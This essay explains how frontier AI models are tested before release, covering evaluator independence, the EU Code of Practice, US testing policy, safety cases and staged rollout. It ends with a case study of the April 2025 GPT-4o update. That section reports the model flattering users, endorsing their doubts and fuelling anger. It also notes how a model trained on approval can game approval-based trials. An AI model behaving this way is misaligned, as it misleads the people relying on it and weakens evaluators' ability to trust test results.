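For sensitive test items, a developer can publish one example with the dangerous parts blacked out, so that readers can still see whether the test requires a remembered fact or a detailed laboratory plan. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, which left unclear what kind of answer the questions required. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single question would preserve many of the benefits of keeping the rest private. The developer could also choose a question it no longer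 uses for scoring.

Under STREAM, a developer may disclose sensitive details confidentially to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement about them in the report. The report then loses no points for omitting the details. This keeps them secret, but readers have to trust the independent body instead of checking the evidence themselves. The statement is more useful if it specifies what the body examined, because confirming that a test exists is much easier than reading the questions and a sample of the model's answers.

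## Who tests before release, and how do results decide it?

A developer's own staff run most of the tests on an unreleased model. Some companies also bring in outside evaluators, such as METR, and several governments have institutes that test models, such as Britain's AISI. In most cases the developer alone decides whether the results are good enough for release.

### Access, time and independence

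The developer's team has by far the best access. It can search the training data, study the model's internal activity and run versions without safeguards, months before launch if necessary. Its weakness is that its employer wants to release the model. A tester who reports a bad result may delay a product that colleagues have spent a year building.

Outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to hope for a good result, but they depend on the developer for the model, for information about it and often for permission to publish. Anthropic, for example, could edit the summary of METR's review of Claude Mythos 5.2. Outside evaluators may also hesitate to criticise a company that decides whether to invite them back. They also tend to get a model only when training is nearly complete and the launch date is close.

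A government institute has no product to sell, and its staff may know secrets about weapons or hacking that a company's testers don't. But it usually tests at a developer's invitation. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), started this way in 2024, when NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give it access to major new models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. No law sets out CAISI's duties, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a funding ceiling of $20 million, very little for an institute that must keep up with several of the world's richest companies.

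Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from these tests. Evaluators agree to protect commercial information, and governments classify some of their methods. There are good reasons for both, but a reader who is told only that an institute tested a model doesn't know how long the institute had or whether it found anything.

### What the EU Code requires

The most detailed public rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers the most advanced general-purpose models. Its drafters expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies. Before putting such a model on the European market, a developer must assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

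The tests need three qualities:

- **Internal validity:** the result is as accurate as possible within the test itself. Developers can support this with large samples, repeated runs, close reading of transcripts and checks that test items stayed out of the training data.
- **External validity:** the result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Developers can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world and how varied it is.
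- **Reproducibility:** other researchers who use the same data, code and conditions get consistent results.

A developer can achieve most of the internal validity it needs by spending money and taking care, but external validity is much harder. The Code suggests documenting the differences between a test and real use, which lets a reader judge how far to trust the result but doesn't make those differences any smaller.

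The developer also has to elicit the model's abilities at least as well as potential misusers could. Its testers should get suitable access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Four weeks is enough for a good deal of benchmarking and red teaming, but the laboratory trial with novices took twice that long.

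Besides running its own tests, the developer must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each of these risks. An evaluator is independent if it doesn't depend on the developer for finance, operations or management, and reaches its own conclusions. The developer doesn't need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second is if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

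Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it meets its duties under the AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, which does this work for the Commission, does not approve models before release. A developer must submit its safety report by the day of release, but if the Office agrees, the developer can send an interim version by then and the rest up to 15 business days later.

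A small office will struggle to check such reports properly. When the chapter appeared in 2025, the experts who had led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They pointed out that AISI, even with no regulation to enforce, had recruited leading specialists by hiring quickly and paying salaries that were unusually high for government.

### The "similarly safe" exemption

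The exemption has a sensible purpose. If a company has thoroughly tested a large model and then releases a smaller, weaker version of it, another month of outside testing would probably be a waste of scarce experts. A model qualifies, for a given risk, if it meets these conditions in comparison with a "safe reference model":

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
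2. On lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, the new model's scores are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

A model that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluation before release, and its developer no longer has to give independent evaluators free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report. Outsiders are therefore less likely to find out if the comparison is wrong.

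The benchmark comparison is weak evidence for several of the same reasons as other benchmark results, including the margin of error. Suppose the reference model scores 50% on 100 hacking problems, and the new model would score 58% on an unlimited supply of similar problems. If the developer treats any statistically insignificant difference as negligible, the new model passes about 79% of the time. With 2,500 problems, it would almost never pass. A developer who reads the rule this way therefore has an incentive to use a small, imprecise test.

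Under a stricter reading, the developer would have to show that any increase is small. If both models score 50%, the developer would need about 4,800 problems for the 95% interval for the difference to exclude an increase of more than 2 points. Comparing the models problem by problem might halve that number, but 2,400 is still a lot for a lightweight benchmark. The Code's instruction to allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error favours the stricter reading, but the Code doesn't give a number.

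Even a precise comparison can miss a real difference between models. A saturated benchmark may not distinguish a moderately dangerous model from a very dangerous one, and an unsuitable scaffold can hide a large improvement. Developers usually want the scaffold that gets the best performance, but in tests for dangerous capabilities they would benefit from a worse one because it makes the model look safer.

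Benchmarks of ability also don't measure what a model tends to do. The third condition covers differences in tendencies, but only those the developer knows about, and outside testing is one of the main ways to discover the others.

The reference models are also a problem, because any model on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 can serve as one without having gone through the Code's full assessment, if there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A model that used the exemption can apparently become a reference model once it has completed the rest of the process. Ten successive models could then each be slightly more capable than the last, with no outside evaluator examining any of them. A better rule would compare each new model with the last one that outside evaluators had tested.

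### Testing in the United States

American policy relies on voluntary access, and it has changed several times in 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

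The agencies also had to design a framework under which developers can let the government examine such models for up to 30 days before giving them to "other trusted partners". The 30 days are counted back from the release to those partners, who may get a model well before the public does. The order rules out using this section to create any compulsory licence or preclearance. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the planned review period had been 90 days, and a company may find it hard to refuse a review because refusal could damage its reputation and attract national security scrutiny.

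On 3 August a White House official said that the tests were final, but gave no details of the metrics or of how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters). The White House also declined to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. By then federal agencies were facing a lawsuit, and the campaign group Protect Democracy had criticised the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

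Some of the secrecy is easy to defend, because developers can't train on classified test items and attackers can't learn from them. But without revealing any test items, the government could publish how much time its testers had, what kinds of ability they measured and how it reports the results.

In September the administration also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the second time within a month that it had not submitted a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

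The administration then dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites an 11 October Telegraph report. AISI's December findings include tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so it has regained at least some access. But for a few weeks, one of the most experienced public testers lost access to an important model because of a request with no public legal basis.

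On 29 September the White House published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. Independent audits and stronger internal controls are central to it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The task force that now oversees this work adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December its chairs and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The deadline for hiring external safety auditors is the end of December (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, quoting Semafor). Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White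 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

If these auditors check only that a company followed its own procedure, they could approve a bad test that was carefully applied. The companies will also choose and pay the auditors, who could then become financially dependent on them, which the EU's definition of an independent evaluator rules out.

| | EU Code of Practice | US framework under the June 2026 order |
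|---|---|---|
| Risks | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation, plus others the developer identifies | Advanced hacking abilities |
| Testers | The developer and, with two exceptions, independent evaluators | Government agencies, if the developer agrees |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most tests | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Are the rules public? | Yes | Not as of 10 September 2026 |
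| If the risk is too high | The developer must not proceed until it has reduced the risk | The order gives no power to stop a release |

The two periods are almost the same length, since 20 business days is four weeks, but the European figure is a minimum and the American one a maximum.

Two states have their own laws, but neither requires developers to submit their models to an outside tester. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which was due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements.

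### Should outside testing be compulsory?

The best argument for compulsion is that a developer doesn't bear all of the harm its model might do. Let $p$ be the probability, after testing, that a model is unsafe. Let $L$ be the harm from releasing an unsafe model and $D$ the cost of delaying a safe one. Release is the better choice when the expected harm is smaller than the expected cost of delay:

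$$pL < (1-p)D, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p < \frac{D}{D+L}.$$

If the harm would be 100 times as bad as the delay, the developer should release only when $p$ is below about 1%. But if the developer bears all the loss from a delay and only a tenth of the harm, with strangers bearing the rest, its own limit rises to about 9%. Even an honest developer may therefore release models that are too risky for everyone else.

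Requiring tests would also make testers' access to models dependable. While testing is voluntary, a company can stop cooperating when a result would be most inconvenient, or when a government asks it to stop. A common rule could also help careful developers, because their competitors would have to wait as long as they do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* argues that people should not have to accept important claims about AI entirely on "institutional faith" when they could have verifiable evidence.

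Opponents can reply that the tests aren't good enough to be given legal force. AISI itself judged in 2024 that the science was too new for outsiders to certify a model as safe. A compulsory test that everybody passes could do harm if it makes customers and officials less careful. Developers would also tune their models to the test, making it less informative, much as a popular test set becomes less informative when researchers keep reusing it.

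Other objections are practical. Qualified evaluators are scarce, as the EU's exception for failed searches implies. Each outside tester adds another place from which a model could be stolen or escape, and several of the 2026 break-ins began in a test environment that an outside partner had built. Delay does real harm when a model would help people find and repair security flaws. Small companies would find the expense hardest to bear. The June order rests on a broader objection, that heavy regulation would slow American innovation. A government that can hold back a model for testing could also use that power for political ends, especially if its tests are secret.

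These objections are much stronger against requiring models to pass a test than against requiring developers to give testers access. A rule can require developers to let qualified people look for dangers and report what they find, even if it is unsettled whether a test can certify safety. If evaluators are scarce, the rule can start with the few most capable models. The risk of theft and escape remains, so the rule would need security standards for the testers too.

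### From a result to a decision

The usual way to turn test scores, transcripts and expert opinions into a release decision is to set thresholds in advance. Under the EU Code, a developer defines measurable risk tiers based on the model's abilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer also describes the safeguards needed at each tier, and may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable.

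A developer must also leave a safety margin. Suppose it believes a model becomes dangerous when the model can solve 60% of a set of hacking problems. If better prompts and tools often add 10 points, and attackers will keep improving them after release, the developer should act at 50% or below. The Code lists the track record of similar assessments as one factor to consider in setting the margin. A company that publishes forecasts and checks them after release would have such a record.

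Fixed thresholds make a bad result harder to explain away, but people still have to use judgement. Anthropic, for instance, relied largely on experts' opinions to decide whether Mythos 5.1 had reached its higher weapons threshold. A mixture of evidence may give a more accurate picture than a score, but it is harder to commit to in advance and gives the people who want to launch more room to argue.

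A safety case lays out such an argument so that others can inspect it. Engineers have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) sort arguments that an AI model is safe into four kinds: the model cannot cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the model could cause harm but can be trusted not to, or credible AI advisers judge it safe.

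Here is a simple case for a model that might help somebody attack a hospital's computers:

1. **Claim:** releasing the model will not materially raise the risk of such attacks.
2. **Inability:** even with good tools and no safeguards, the model can't complete the attack. The evidence is a series of capability evaluations.
3. **Control:** if it could, the classifiers would block the attempt. The evidence is a red-teaming campaign.
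4. **Defeaters:** the case fails if a new scaffold greatly raises the model's scores, or if somebody publishes a reliable jailbreak.

Only one of the two arguments, inability or control, has to be right. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But if the same testers used the same weak methods for both, one mistake could undermine the whole case, and the chance that both are wrong might be close to 10%. Within a single argument, every step has to be right, so five independent steps that are each 95% certain give a conclusion that is only 77% certain. A written case lets an outsider find the weak step. The Code comes close to requiring a written case, since developers must justify their decision in detail and list the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification.

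### Internal use, staged release and retesting

Most developers use a model themselves before they sell it. This produces evidence that no benchmark can, because employees give the model real work, including its obstacles. Anthropic, for example, monitored how its staff used Mythos 5.1. Internal use is also risky, because an agent working inside an AI company may have access to the company's code, its security systems and the training of the next model. The EU Code partly addresses this risk by requiring lighter tests during development, but it requires a full assessment only before the model goes on the market or after certain later changes.

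In a staged release, the developer then gives the model to a small group and widens access as evidence accumulates. The group might be vetted organisations, as with Mythos, or a random sample of ordinary users. A company with 100 million conversations a day could route 1% of them to a new model for one day. If reliable monitoring found no serious failures in those million conversations, the company could use the rule of three to estimate that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million, a far lower limit than it could get from a few thousand test prompts.

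The drawback is that real people encounter the failures. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, about ten people would encounter one on that first day. Staging therefore suits failures that the company can detect and reverse. It doesn't help with failures that appear only after months of use, and a developer can't take back a model's parameters after publishing them.

After release, a change to the model can make the old test results obsolete. Under the EU Code, the developer must update its safety report if it has reason to think that the report's justification no longer holds. Such reasons include further training, new tools, more computing time per answer, new kinds of use and serious incidents. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. It is hard to recognise which changes are important enough to require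 an update, and a company can easily misjudge a small one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made this mistake with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the decision to release the update.

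The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of the model's memory of past conversations. It also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

| Evidence before the launch | What it showed |
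|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style |
| Test of sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI chose to rely on good test results despite a few experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The results were weaker evidence than they looked because the user trials measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and those ratings were now also used in training. The trials were therefore not a fully independent check. A model that has learned to win approval will probably do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for people.

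The safety tests that could block a launch also missed the problem, because they mostly covered malicious users seeking dangerous help. Here the harm came from the model agreeing with users who weren't malicious. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this had become part of the release process. A basic test would not have been difficult. A tester can ask the model for its opinion of a bad business plan, presenting it once as the tester's own idea and once as a stranger's, and compare the answers.

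The company watched the first two days of use and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed how it decides on releases. It said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or personality flaws, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was an expert's impression and the user trials looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early phase for volunteers to try a model and comment on it. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, which it had not done in this case.

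A company that lets an impression block launches will block some harmless ones. It can limit the delay by treating the impression as a reason to run a specific test. In April 2025, writing the business-plan test might have delayed the launch by a few days.

The EU Code, which came out three months later, probably would not have caught the problem. The update changed the model's manner much more than its abilities, so it could have passed a benchmark comparison with the previous version. Sycophancy isn't one of the four risks that every developer must assess, although public mental health is on the longer list of risks to consider. The Code's best safeguard would have been its ban on ignoring known differences, but before the launch OpenAI knew only that some of its testers thought the model felt slightly off.
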